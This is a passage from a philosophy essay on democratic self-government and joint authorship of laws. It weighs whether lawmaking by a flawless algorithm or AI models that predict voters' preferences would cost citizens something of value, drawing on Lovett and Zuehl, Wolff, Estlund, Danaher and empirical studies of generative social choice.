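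Lovett and Zuehl show that millions of people could meet the conditions, but whether any electorate has met them is an empirical question, and they offer no evidence on it. A clarinetist can hear the drummer, but a voter in Ohio knows little about what voters in Oregon intend. Theories of joint intention usually require all participants to know of each other's intentions and to know that the others know. Lovett and Zuehl consider this too demanding for large groups and leave open what should replace it. Their account convinces me about what shared authorship would be, but much less about how much of it existing democracies have.

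The account has fairly clear implications for Guerrero's lottocracy. The members of a randomly chosen legislature could be joint authors of its laws. Everyone else's intentions would have no causal influence on those laws, so the laws would not be theirs.

Lovett and Zuehl also describe small societies in which elders decide everything but hold power only as long as the community supports them. Such a community is the author of its rule by elders, but it is the author of their decisions only if it also determines their policies. A town that could dismiss its AI at any meeting but had no influence on the prices would be in the same position.

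### The People as one agent

The objection from control would no longer apply if a single agent, the People, made the decision. Wellman, writing with Andrew Altman, took a view of this kind, holding that the right of political self-determination belongs irreducibly to the group.

Christian List and Philip Pettit gave the best-known defense of the idea that groups can be agents, and it does not rely on a mysterious group mind. It starts from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three Millford councillors agree that the town should build a reservoir if and only if it needs one and can afford one.

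| | Does the town need it? | Can the town afford it? | Should the town build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Councillor B | Yes | No | No |
| Councillor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor's answers are consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on connected questions like these if it must accept any consistent views from members, treat all members alike, and settle every question by the same rule.

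A council that wants to be consistent must therefore sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. It could follow its majorities on need and cost, and build the reservoir although two of the three councillors oppose it. List and Pettit think that a group which forms its judgments this way and acts on them is an agent, and that one cannot work out its view on each question just from its members' views on that question. Townsend, in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, questions how such a group could begin. On Pettit's theory, individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason collectively, but it is hard to see how they could take that step together unless they were already an agent.

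Lovett and Zuehl can accept that group agents exist. They object that if the People's will is distinct from every citizen's will, it is mysterious why the People's autonomy should be good for any citizen. On their own account, the intentions belong to individuals, although each person's intention depends on the attitudes of others. This answers Wellman's question about individuals better, because it identifies something that a member of a self-governing group has and a king's subject lacks.

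The two approaches can conflict over a single decision, as in the reservoir case. If the council builds the reservoir, List and Pettit can say that the council decided, consistently and for reasons. But only Councillor A intended the result, so nobody is its joint author. At most, the three councillors share an intention to follow a procedure. The idea of a group agent seems useful for saying whose decision it was and who must answer for it, which is a large part of what Slater wants from authorization, but it does not explain why Councillor B should be glad that the decision was the council's own.

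### Non-voters and very large electorates

On Lovett and Zuehl's account, a resident who wanted the reservoir and got it without voting is not an author of that outcome, because authorship requires at least some causal influence. They accept this and say that the politically apathetic miss out on part of what makes democracy valuable.

So when "the community" is said to have decided something, the decision may express the joint intention of only a minority. If 60% of those entitled to vote do so and 55% of them vote yes, the result expresses the joint intention of at most a third of the electorate. The proportion falls further if autonomous choice requires some knowledge and rationality, as Lovett argues in *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*. He thinks equality cannot fully explain why it matters that citizens are ignorant, reason with bias and readily take their opinions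 from political elites. If everyone were equally ignorant, something would still have gone wrong, even though nobody would have an unfair advantage.

Another worry is that one vote among 300 million makes a person an author only in name. The French liberal Benjamin Constant wrote that the influence of an individual in a modern state is "lost in the multitude". Lovett and Zuehl reply that a person's authorship depends on how much the shared intention influenced the outcome, not on how much she influenced it individually. Sharing an intention with millions of people does not weaken it, and is often why it succeeds. Each person must still contribute something to the outcome, as each atom of a thrown brick contributes something to breaking the window.

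Lovett and Zuehl deny that this would make it harmless to put a person's marriage to a national vote, though critics might say it would, since she would still be a joint author of the result. They argue that she would often lose the vote and have to marry someone she did not want, and then she would have authored nothing. Even if she won, her authorship would be fragile, because it would have vanished if she had wanted someone else, and people want their private choices to be theirs whichever way they choose.

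I think the reply succeeds against Constant's claim that individual authorship disappears in a large state. It is less convincing about degrees of authorship. If only the influence of the shared intention counts, a reluctant voter who spent ten minutes at the polls is as much an author of Social Security as an organizer who campaigned for it for ten years. Most people would give the organizer more credit, but doing so requires giving some weight to individual contributions, and then some of the worry about size would return.

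### Outvoted citizens and the case for unanimity

Residents who vote no and lose did take part, but the charges do not express their intentions. Lovett and Zuehl say that winners enjoy more self-government than losers, and that a deeply divided society can achieve less of it than a united one. Losers can still have some, however. They may have won earlier elections, and most of the law in force dates from those. People can also be joint authors of a policy's general character while disagreeing about its details. British citizens who differ over whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service may share the intention that it should exist. Where people agree only that a matter should go to a vote, they are at least joint authors of how it is decided, though Lovett and Zuehl admit that this falls far short of authoring the decision itself.

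None of this helps a permanent minority much. If Millford's tenants lose every vote on water charges to its homeowners, they share relatively little in the town's autonomy. Lovett and Zuehl conclude that self-government is often easier to achieve in smaller communities, and that there is special reason to draw boundaries around people who tend to agree. They regard this as a merit of their view, but it has the uncomfortable implication that a town could increase its measured autonomy by redrawing its border to exclude its tenants. Gosepath (2001), in *Democracy out of Reason?*, had complained that an argument for democracy centered on self-government relies on the possibility of consensus and neglects dissent. Lovett and Zuehl do consider dissent, but they treat it as a drawback.

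Neufeld (2019), in *Shared intentions, public reason, and political autonomy*, also starts from an amended version of Bratman's theory. He builds on John Rawls's idea that equal citizens impose rules on one another as a corporate body, and holds that they realize full political autonomy as members of a "civic people" who reason together publicly. This account may offer more to outvoted citizens, because they can take part in the shared reasoning even if they cannot count as having authored the resulting policy.

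The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff thought that the position of the outvoted citizen shows a fault in democracy. In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), he took from Kant the idea that autonomy means submitting only to laws one has made for oneself, and added that everyone has a continuing duty to be autonomous. Autonomous people may do what a government tells them, but never simply because it told them. A passenger on a sinking ship, for example, may follow the captain's orders because disobedience would cause dangerous confusion, and she would follow another passenger's orders for the same reason if people had begun to obey that passenger instead. A state, however, claims a right to be obeyed simply because it gave the order.

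The only arrangement Wolff found that reconciles this claim with autonomy is a direct democracy in which everyone votes on every law and a law passes only if everyone agrees. Nobody then faces a law that she did not will. Members with sharply opposed interests might still all agree on rules for compulsory arbitration, for instance, and then be bound by awards that go against them. Wolff thought that a utopian community or a kibbutz might live this way for some years, but he recognized that a single negative vote can bring everything to a halt.

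He rejected the usual substitutes, representation and majority rule. An agent who votes exactly as instructed preserves the voter's autonomy, but a member of parliament does not. If an election involves four issues with three, four, two and three possible positions, there are 72 combinations, so most voters will find no candidate who shares their views on all four. Citizens who promise to obey the majority may be bound by that promise, but they give up their autonomy by making it, just as they would if they promised to obey a monarch or a dictator chosen by lot each day.

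Unanimity has problems that Wolff passes over quickly. It guarantees only that everyone willed the law on the day it passed. A resident who later changes her mind lives under a law she no longer wills, and one who comes of age the year after lives under a law she never voted on. Unanimity could also let one voter in a town of 10,001 keep charges in place that the other 10,000 all wanted to change.

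Obeying an authority may not mean giving up autonomy at all. Viehoff points out that, in a straightforward sense, "I always act on my own judgment". Someone who obeys a law has judged that it gives her a reason to act, just as someone who ignores it has judged that it does not. He is answering a different argument, one from fairness, but the point also applies to Wolff. Wolff could reply that the passenger on the sinking ship judges the situation for herself, whereas the obedient citizen has stopped judging whether the law is a good one. It is still disputed whether a majority's decision can itself be a reason to comply. Viehoff thinks it sometimes can, because by obeying, citizens keep certain considerations out of relationships that should be equal. That may give an outvoted resident a good reason to pay her water bill, but it does not mean that she made the decision to impose the charge.

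Lovett and Zuehl's account suggests a less drastic response: treating autonomy as a matter of degree. Wolff is right that the outvoted resident is not an author of this law. But it does not follow that she is no more self-governing than a subject of General Franco, a comparison Wolff makes, since she helped to decide other laws and may help to repeal this one. Wolff also grants that giving up some autonomy can be reasonable, as when patients defer to a doctor.

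Reiter makes a more recent case against representation in *The Authorship Principle*. He defines democracy as collective authorship and argues that even elected representatives separate citizens from the power to make law. Lovett and Zuehl disagree. They argue that citizens can be the distant source of a policy by choosing representatives who share their views or removing those who depart from them. They take no position on whether direct or representative democracy does this better.

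Wolff's practical proposal was to attach a voting machine to every television set. The networks would broadcast debates each evening, and the whole nation would vote on bills every Friday. He knew that a simple majority would still leave some people outvoted, but thought the scheme immeasurably closer to genuine democracy than anything that then existed. He was content to let committees of experts draft the bills.

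## What is lost when a flawless algorithm makes the laws

Zuehl (2016), in *Collective Self-Determination*, devised a case in which nobody votes at all, the opposite extreme from Wolff's Friday votes. As Lovett and Zuehl tell it, a reliable deity creates an algorithm that returns perfectly just laws when someone enters the current conditions of society. A country could amend its constitution to replace its legislature with this algorithm. Lovett and Zuehl think that its citizens would lose something of democratic value, even though their laws would be better than any a legislature had given them.

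Lovett and Zuehl begin with a more familiar example, the benevolent dictator. A competent dictator might prevent famine, keep the peace and respect everyone's rights, and the country would still seem to lack something. But dictatorship differs from democracy in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. The subjects have no say, one person stands above all the others, and that person might turn cruel. The algorithm is a cleaner test because its laws are perfect by stipulation and no person rules. If something is still lost, the explanation must be something other than worse laws or a human superior.

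"Perfectly just" has to describe the content of the laws, apart from who makes them. If justice itself required citizens to make their own laws, a perfectly just algorithm would presumably start by restoring the legislature. A flawless algorithm would also have to write laws that people can live under. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the possibility that AI agents could instead write judicial opinions that humans cannot decipher, or laws that humans cannot follow in practice.

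Lovett and Zuehl explain the loss by saying that citizens are no longer joint authors of their laws. There are at least six other explanations, and several of them are less convincing when an algorithm replaces the human ruler.

| What citizens might lose | Do they still lose it when no person rules? |
|---|---|
| Equal power | No, since everyone has none |
| Freedom from domination | No, if the algorithm has no will and its laws are just |
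| Freedom from coercion that ignores their judgment | Partly, since people still enforce the laws |
| A social world of their own making | Yes, but this is hard to separate from joint authorship |
| Someone to hold to account | Partly, though flawless laws leave little to complain of |
| Civic ability | Yes, over time |

### Equality and domination

Kolodny (2023) argues in *The Pecking Order* that people have claims against inferiority, meaning that nobody should stand above or below anybody else. Sharp (2023), reviewing the book, explains that Kolodny does not reduce these claims to more familiar ones, such as claims to better circumstances or respect for one's rights. Democracy helps satisfy them because it gives no citizen more power over the laws than another.

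Everyone is equally powerless under the algorithm, so Kolodny has nothing to object to and may even have a reason to prefer it. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) explain his distinction between "positive" procedures, which give people some influence over the result, and "merely equal" ones, such as a military draft lottery, which give nobody any. On their reading, a concern for equality generally favors merely equal procedures, because a group can capture a procedure that people can influence and use it to rise above everyone else.

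Viehoff's version is harder to dismiss. He thinks equal power helps make possible a valuable relationship among citizens, something like friendship. Lovett and Zuehl accept this, and they imagine a society in which custom fixes the terms of every friendship, so that friends must always be polite and may never be sarcastic. Two friends there could be exact equals, but their friendship would be better if they could change its terms. Citizens under the algorithm are in a similar position, because the law settles much of what they can expect of one another, such as how much tax each of them pays. Their relationship would probably suffer, but only because they could not shape it. They would still be equals, but they would have lost authorship of its terms.

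Citizens can also have authorship without equality. Mill wanted to give extra votes to the well educated. Lovett and Zuehl point out that citizens with unequal votes could still form joint intentions and turn them into law.

Domination depends on what others could do to a person, whether or not they do it. Philip Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes but who is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he pleased. As Sparks and Jayaram describe Pettit's view, only an agent can dominate, because domination requires the capacity to interfere intentionally and arbitrarily in someone's choices. They argue that automated systems have no wills, so nobody's fate depends on a system's mood or on showing it enough deference. They are writing about machines that apply the law, for example in bail decisions, but their argument seems to carry over to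 machines that make it.

Some republicans, as philosophers in Pettit's tradition are known, deny that domination requires a dominator. Dorothea Gädeke imagines a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower a man as easily as a woman, but the authorities would effectively punish him only for attacking a man. The system that gives women a lower standing therefore dominates them, even when no mugger is present. A legislative algorithm could dominate people in this sense by assigning some of them to a lower caste. A perfectly just algorithm would not do that, so this account of domination does not explain the loss either.

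The argument that nothing dominates people who live under an algorithm's laws might not apply to an AI with aims of its own. Sparks and Jayaram set aside advanced AI that has something equivalent to a will. Zuehl's algorithm is more like a formula, but Landru, which interprets what the public wants and decides what to do about it, is closer to being an agent. The argument weakens as a lawmaking AI becomes less like a formula.

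### Coercion and alienation

Anna Stilz argues that state coercion threatens people's autonomy, but that they can remain autonomous if the coercion reflects their own views about who should govern them and how. Lovett and Zuehl reply that only an agent can coerce. If so, Stilz's account implies that replacing the legislature with an algorithm would remove a source of coercion without reducing self-rule, which Lovett and Zuehl find implausible.

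Their reply seems too quick, because the algorithm replaces only the legislature. If it set Millford's water charges and a household refused to pay, a human employee would still come to shut off the water, enforcing a rule that no resident had helped make. Lovett and Zuehl say only that the ultimate source of the law would no longer coerce anyone. Stilz could answer that officials would still coerce people, and that this coercion would no longer reflect the judgment of those subject to it.

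However, her explanation makes the loss depend on what people think. Citizens who believed that the algorithm ought to govern them might be as autonomous under it as under a parliament, whereas Slater found something missing even after the citizens had voted for Landru. Lovett and Zuehl also object more generally that theories of this kind treat self-government only as a protection against something bad. On such theories, people whom no state had ever coerced would have no reason to want self-government.

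Alienation can arise even without a ruler. Zuehl argues in his dissertation that popular control is valuable in two ways. It lets people see their institutions as extensions of their own agency, which he calls the "prosthetic function" of self-determination, and it lets the institutions express the people's values, so that people can be at home in their social world. In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman reports a similar argument that if policies do not come from our own agency, we could reasonably feel alienated from the world they create, even if they reliably serve our interests.

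If alienation is a feeling, the algorithm may not cause it, since people might feel at home under laws that treated them justly, and many feel estranged from laws their own parliament passed. If alienation is the fact that the laws do not come from the citizens' agency, the algorithm certainly causes it, but that fact is very close to what Lovett and Zuehl call a lack of joint authorship. Alienation then mainly explains why joint authorship is worth having, rather than offering a competing explanation of what is lost.

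### Accountability and civic ability

The philosopher John Tasioulas, in *The classical key to the AI revolution* (Engelsberg Ideas), objects to replacing democratic decisions with a system that works out which option has the most support, partly because it leaves out the agency and accountability that belong to a collective decision. He adds that people want a judge who can answer personally for a ruling that may take away someone's liberty, and he thinks a machine without autonomy cannot be responsible in that way.

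Most of the reason for holding lawmakers to account disappears when the laws are flawless, because there is no bad law to blame anyone for. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that accountability might still matter because it lets citizens judge the officials who judge them, and resent and reproach those officials in the expectation that they will feel it. Part of the inequality in a caste system is that the lower castes cannot properly blame the upper ones. A citizen can criticize a machine's decision, but there is no point in resenting the machine. Sparks and Jayaram compare this to a marriage in which the spouses share decisions equally and can object to them, but never blame each other. They are not sure that citizens need to be able to blame their rulers, since society isn't a marriage.

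Their idea fits a sentencing hearing better than it fits legislation. Few citizens ever face a legislator in person, and resenting someone for a perfectly just law would usually be a mistake. But when an algorithm makes the laws, no one answers for them, including the citizens, who could not take credit for a generous pension system.

The worry about civic ability goes back at least to Mill. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he expected people ruled by a good despot of superhuman ability to become passive, because people who cannot affect public affairs have little reason to think about them. Lafont similarly argues against political shortcuts that expect citizens to defer blindly to others. Many laws achieve their aims only if citizens do their part, so a government cannot simply disregard citizens' convictions. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026)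 extends the worry to institutions that use AI. It argues that legitimacy depends on practice, and that an institution could keep producing safe outputs while losing the habits that make its authority answerable.

Citizens' abilities could wither even if nobody ruled over them and the laws were just. This could matter a great deal if the algorithm ever stopped working, because people who had forgotten how to legislate would have to start again. But the loss is a side effect, and the country might reduce it by teaching debate in schools. People could also still run their unions, clubs and churches. The loss also takes time. If the algorithm replaced the legislature for a single session of a few months, nobody's abilities would wither, but on Lovett and Zuehl's account the citizens would still not be joint authors of that session's laws. If something is missing even then, Mill's argument does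 not explain it.

### The instrumentalist answer

Instrumentalists, who hold that democracy is valuable only for its results, can say that citizens under the algorithm lose nothing of value and explain why people think otherwise. People who gave up their say over the laws have often come to regret it, so wariness is reasonable, and telling someone to assume the laws are perfect may not remove it. Lovett and Zuehl offer little to a reader who finds this convincing, because they argue that other theories cannot account for the loss but rely on the reader to see that there is one.

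Lovett and Zuehl's reliance on this reaction is a bit risky. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did 40% of Americans, 31% of the British and over 75% of Chinese respondents. The survey question was not about a flawless algorithm, and many respondents may just have been tired of their politicians. Even so, the figures suggest that many people do not share the reaction, or do not give it much weight.

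Instrumentalism has a drawback too. Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI that has analyzed all existing digital content, from Confucius to computer programs, and can correct for the biases in it. It identifies what people want but rules by its own judgment of justice and the common good. An instrumentalist can object that present AI is biased and vulnerable to manipulation by hackers, but engineers might one day fix these faults. If they did, Lechterman argues, a consistent instrumentalist would have to regard handing over power as "a moral obligation".

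Lechterman does not think egalitarians are necessarily better placed to object to an algocrat. Giving some people more power than others suggests they are wiser or worthier, but an algocrat does not live among us or demand privileges as a reward for ruling. He concludes that anyone troubled by the algocrat needs a stronger case for democracy, and mentions autonomy as one possible basis for that case. He does not conclude that democracy is obsolete.

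### Expertise and the right to rule

Instrumentalists argue that if someone would rule better, they should rule. Estlund is known for resisting this step, on the grounds that expertise does not give anyone the right to rule. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* sets out the argument that Estlund has in mind.

1. There are standards, independent of any procedure, for judging political decisions.
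2. Some people know better than others what meets those standards.
3. Decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people have all or most of the authority to make them.
4. So authority should be concentrated in their hands.

Estlund calls rule by experts epistocracy. He can grant that such experts exist and still reject their rule, because rulers must be able to justify their procedures with reasons that the people under them can understand and accept, and knowing more than others does not show that they can.

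The same reply works against the algorithm up to a point. The algorithm's accuracy is an excellent reason to consult it, but does not authorize it to make laws. Estlund's point is about the right to rule, however, and does not cover what people would lose if they chose to obey the algorithm anyway.

Estlund's later work does not identify the loss either. *Epistocratic Paternalism* (Estlund 2019) describes democracy as roughly "symmetrical subjection", in which no one has legal power over another person who lacks the same power over them. Estlund considers whether people have a right against asymmetrical subjection, which epistocracy would violate. The algorithm would not violate this right, at least in lawmaking, because no citizen would have the power to make law for another.

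Danaher modeled his argument on Estlund's. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in them and comprehend them, and that increasing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it limits both. His example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. Because very different products end up side by side, the workers need the algorithm to plot their route. They know the aim is efficiency, but none of them could keep track of the stock. Danaher fears that public decision-making could gradually reach the same state as people adopt a series of systems, each for good reasons.

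A flawless algorithm might avoid half of this threat. It could explain clearly why each law is just, but that would not allow anyone to participate. The argument would then depend entirely on the claim that legitimacy requires participation, which an instrumentalist denies. Danaher defends a mixed view, on which procedures and results both count, partly by pointing out that caring only about results could justify cruelty to witnesses if it produced more accurate verdicts. That is a good reason to care about how a procedure treats people, but it doesn't show that people must take part in making every law.

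*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* questions whether opacity alone makes a government illegitimate. If the paper is right, Danaher's argument depends even more on participation.

### Whether the case is too fantastic to judge

Lovett and Zuehl report that some philosophers find the legislative algorithm too fantastic to assess with confidence. They reply that it resembles something familiar, an entrenched constitution written by people long dead. Many people find such a constitution undemocratic, even though neither a document nor the dead can be anyone's social superior. Kolodny agrees that there is no social hierarchy here, but thinks that if a rigid constitution is objectionable, it is only because of its results. Lovett and Zuehl respond that the algorithm's results are excellent by stipulation, so an objection to it cannot rest on its results.

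The constitution example is meant to make the algorithm seem less strange, and the algorithm example is meant to show that the constitution's results are not its only problem. The two examples fit together well, but the constitution gives someone who distrusts the intuition about the algorithm little independent reason to accept it.

Perhaps the hardest thing to imagine is knowing that a law is perfectly just. Nobody has ever known this, and a reader told to assume it may still worry that the algorithm has made a mistake. An example with more than one just answer reduces that worry. Suppose that Millford no longer needs an old reservoir, and that it would be equally just to turn it into a swimming lake or a nature reserve, so the algorithm does no injustice whichever it picks. Many residents would probably still mind having no part in the choice, even if they had no fear of an unjust result.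 An instrumentalist could reply that the algorithm should find out which option the residents would prefer. That would be better than tossing a coin, but the residents still would not have made the choice.

### Systems with owners

Real systems do not come from a deity, and Danaher considers the objection that the true threat is the elite of programmers and managers behind every algocratic system. He answers that a system can become too complex for even them to understand. He adds that the objection offers little comfort anyway, since rule by programmers would be an epistocracy.

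Sparks and Jayaram consider the same objection from a republican point of view. If a bank automates its lending decisions, its customers have no vote on the criteria and no way to contest a refusal, and the software serves the bankers' interests. The republican philosopher Frank Lovett argues that fixed public rules reduce domination even when the powerful write them, because people at least know what to expect and need not seek anyone's favor. But most republicans, including Pettit, want more than predictable rules. Sparks and Jayaram conclude that automation promotes freedom if the people's representatives introduce the system, if citizens can contest its decisions, and if the system considers only factors that everyone can accept.

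Even Zuehl's algorithm needs someone to enter the current conditions of society. An official who undercounted Millford's poor households could change its water charges without touching the algorithm. Real systems also have owners and designers. Stone and Mittelstadt say that COMPAS, for example, moved some of the state's power to a private company. In an essay for Engelsberg Ideas, Tasioulas warns of a wider shift of governing power from states to corporations. Designers are also harder to blame than officials, because the further they are from a particular decision, the more plausibly they can say they did not foresee it.

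In practice, then, inequality and domination are again serious complaints about lawmaking by AI. They are probably the more urgent ones, since a company that can alter the laws could also make them worse. This does not refute Lovett and Zuehl, who use the algorithm to isolate one loss and do not say that it is the only one. Sparks and Jayaram's conditions for remedying these problems let elected representatives decide whether to introduce the system, so meeting them would also restore some democratic authorization.

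### How much the loss weighs

Lovett and Zuehl concede that in a society as unjust as ours there are "weighty reasons" to adopt the algorithm, and they do not say that people should reject it. They also leave open the possibility that self-government is valuable only if people do it well enough, and that a morally bad life is even worse for being of one's own making. If so, a country that used its self-government to persecute people might lose nothing by giving it up.

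Others who take the loss seriously are also unsure how large it is. Lechterman says it is unclear how much the loss matters, and that many people might accept it in return for dramatic reductions in injustice. Danaher thinks it would be wrong simply to resist algorithmic systems, because they can catch tax evaders whom understaffed agencies miss and, if their designers take care, may treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. Bagg, in *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, imagines an autocracy that performs far better than a gridlocked United States, and thinks appeals to the intrinsic value of popular sovereignty would then start to "ring hollow".

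Estlund doubts that many theorists would insist on democracy whatever the consequences, and he suggests an analogy with personal autonomy. Adults have a right to run their own lives even if someone else would run them better, but that right can give way when a person falls below some threshold of competence and interference would prevent serious mistakes, as with young children. If the same is true of electorates, one that governs tolerably well could keep its power even if a flawless algorithm would govern better, while one that kept making grave mistakes might not. Estlund presents this as a challenge that defenders of democracy have to answer, and he does not claim that they can't.

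The loss of authorship would also fall mostly on people who usually vote with the winning side. On Lovett and Zuehl's account, people who lose nearly every vote share little in their country's self-government, and they are often the people whom unjust laws hurt most. A minority that had been outvoted for fifty years would lose very little authorship and might be treated much more justly.

A country could use the algorithm without having to obey it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) predicts strong pressure to replace human decisions with AI ones, but suggests that people might not want full replacement even by AI that is robustly aligned with their interests. It mentions a milder use, in which AI tells people when lawmakers take up something that matters to them. The algorithm could also draft every law for the legislature to vote on. Citizens would then keep their say and lose only the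 just laws that their legislature rejected. Those laws could be important, because an unjust majority is most likely to reject the laws that would restrain it.

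## Why predicting what people would choose does not replace their choosing

A lawmaking algorithm could aim at what people want instead of at perfect justice. If it knew how every resident of Millford would vote on the water charges, it could set the charges that would have won without a referendum. The residents would pay the same either way, but without the referendum they would not have chosen the charges themselves.

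### From Multivac to software delegates

In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", a computer called Multivac takes in a vast amount of information, picks one "voter of the year", interviews that person briefly and decides who will run the country, without anyone casting a ballot. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, trace the story to two real forecasts. George Gallup predicted Franklin Roosevelt's victory in 1936, and the UNIVAC I computer predicted Dwight Eisenhower's in 1952.

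In *Future Politics* (2018), the British author Jamie Susskind described a system he called data democracy. The people would keep ultimate power, but the government would base some decisions on data about their lives and preferences instead of on votes. Phones, purchases and searches reveal far more about a person than a ballot every few years.

César Hidalgo, who studies collective learning, proposed in a 2018 talk that each citizen have a personal software agent. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) explain in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* that parties offer policies in bundles, so a voter who likes a party's water policy but dislikes its school policy must take both or neither. Few people have time to vote on each policy separately, but agents that could predict their owners' views could do it for them.

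The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in 2004, when he proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It would then act where those wants agreed. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box B overrides his choice and gives him what he would have chosen with better information.

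All these proposals rely on claims about what people would choose, but some of these claims are much easier to check than others. If Hidalgo's agent predicts how its owner would vote today, the owner can say whether it is right, but nobody can check a prediction of how a wiser version of the owner would vote, because that person does not exist.

### How a model predicts what people want

Existing systems are more modest. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) combines voting theory with a large language model, the kind of AI that chatbots use. Ordinary voting rules need a fixed list of options that voters have already ranked or rated, whereas this method can write new options and estimate what people would think of them.

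1. Participants answer open questions about an issue and rate a few sample statements.
2. From these answers, the model predicts how each participant would rate a statement that the participant has never seen.
3. The program looks for groups of participants with similar views, and the model writes statements that each group might support.
4. The program keeps the statement with the strongest predicted support, assigns it to the people who should like it most, sets those people aside and repeats the process with everyone else.

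The result is a short slate of statements meant to represent everyone in proportion. If there are *n* people and *k* statements, each statement stands for about *n*/*k* people. The slate is unfair if at least *n*/*k* people would rate the same missing statement at or above a certain level, while each rates their assigned statement below that level. Fish and colleagues proved that their process never produces an unfair slate if the model predicts and writes perfectly.

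The researchers tested the process in August 2024 on opinions about abortion. The model predicted how 100 US residents had rated statements that the researchers withheld from it. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 levels on a seven-level scale, and when two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. The process then produced five statements, which a fresh sample of 100 people rated. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement to make the average rating as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

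The matching helps explain the high score, and a single request to the model for five statements scored nearly as high, at 78. A good slate also does not settle what the law should be. Three of the five statements favored abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. The slate represented people well partly because it included positions that no single law could satisfy.

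In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) showed that if each predicted rating can be off by up to β levels, a group large enough to deserve a statement may end up with ones that fall short by 2β levels, even with perfect drafting. On a six-level scale, errors of one level could leave such a group with statements that fall two levels short. They also proved that no method relying on equally unreliable predictions can guarantee a smaller shortfall.

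Their own tests show how hard it is to keep people in the process. One slate summarized 41 people's suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, and three others summarized drug reviews. None of the people who wrote the suggestions or reviews rated the slates. A second procedure using the same language model estimated how they would have rated them, and its estimates had a "relatively low correlation" with those of the procedure that built the slates. The method being tested beat four simpler ones on the second procedure's estimates, but nobody knows whether Bowling Green's residents would also prefer its slate.

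### Models that stand in for voters

Gudiño and colleagues tested the kind of prediction that Hidalgo's agents would need. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices, each between two policies drawn from 67 proposals in the programs of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right 77% of the time and three others between 69% and 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also outperformed, in most comparisons, a rule that assumed people always prefer their own side's proposals.

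If a delegate matches its owner's choice 77% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only about a 7% chance of matching ten votes in a row. The models in this test were given only a person's age, sex, education, location and political leaning. They would have predicted the same vote for two neighbors with the same profile, which is closer to forecasting how a type of person would vote than to representing an individual.

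Predictions about whole groups can be much better than predictions about individuals, because individual errors partly cancel out. Real answers from only 5% of the volunteers gave a poor estimate of how popular the proposals were with the full group, with an *R*² of about 30% (100% would be a perfect match). Adding predicted answers for some of the others raised the *R*² to about 75%.

Errors do not cancel out if they are more common in one group than another. All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and college-educated people better than those without a college education. Suppose that 60% of Millford's voters are tenants who all want a discount, and 40% are homeowners who all oppose it. If the model is right about 65% of the tenants and 90% of the homeowners, it will predict that only 43% of voters want the discount, and the measure would fail despite majority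 support. The model would be right about most voters and still get the result wrong, although the Brazilian data do not show errors that large. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready for full use in such a democracy. Some of their models also changed their predictions when the researchers swapped the order of the options.

Richer information about each person probably helps. Revel and Pénigaud cite a 2024 study in which Park and colleagues gave a model a long interview with each participant and had it predict that person's answers. Because people do not always give the same answer twice, the researchers measured the model's accuracy against how consistently participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. By that measure, the model reached 85% accuracy.

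In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to stand in for members of British groups of three to five people, who wrote opinions on political questions and then criticized an AI mediator's draft of a consensus statement. They propose that a model represents someone well if the group's decisions would, on average, be worth as much to the participants as when the person takes part. The model does not need to copy the person exactly, because many details of what someone writes do not affect the outcome. But imitating each remark fairly well may not be enough, because small errors can accumulate over several rounds.

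This is a sensible engineering standard, but it does not test whether the owner authorized the stand-in. A stand-in that always produced the same result as its owner would count as a perfect representative even if the owner had never heard of it. Slater's office assistant met a similar standard by ordering exactly the furniture the employer was about to request.

All of these tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. An argument against prediction based on its errors could therefore stop applying.

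### What a vote adds when the predictions are perfect

Suppose that Millford's system knows exactly how every resident would rank any set of water charges. It still needs a rule for turning the rankings into a decision. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters, which works for three ways of charging for water:

- Four residents prefer a flat fee, then a mixed charge, then a price per cubic meter.
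- Two prefer the mixed charge, then the price per cubic meter, then the flat fee.
- One prefers the price per cubic meter, then the mixed charge, then the flat fee.

The flat fee wins if only first choices count. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, the mixed charge wins by nine points to eight. The residents' wishes are the same in both cases, and the system has complete information about them. People may also vote differently in a secret ballot than by a show of hands, and Revel and Pénigaud doubt that either reveals the "real" will. They conclude that there is no collective will apart from some procedure for expressing it.

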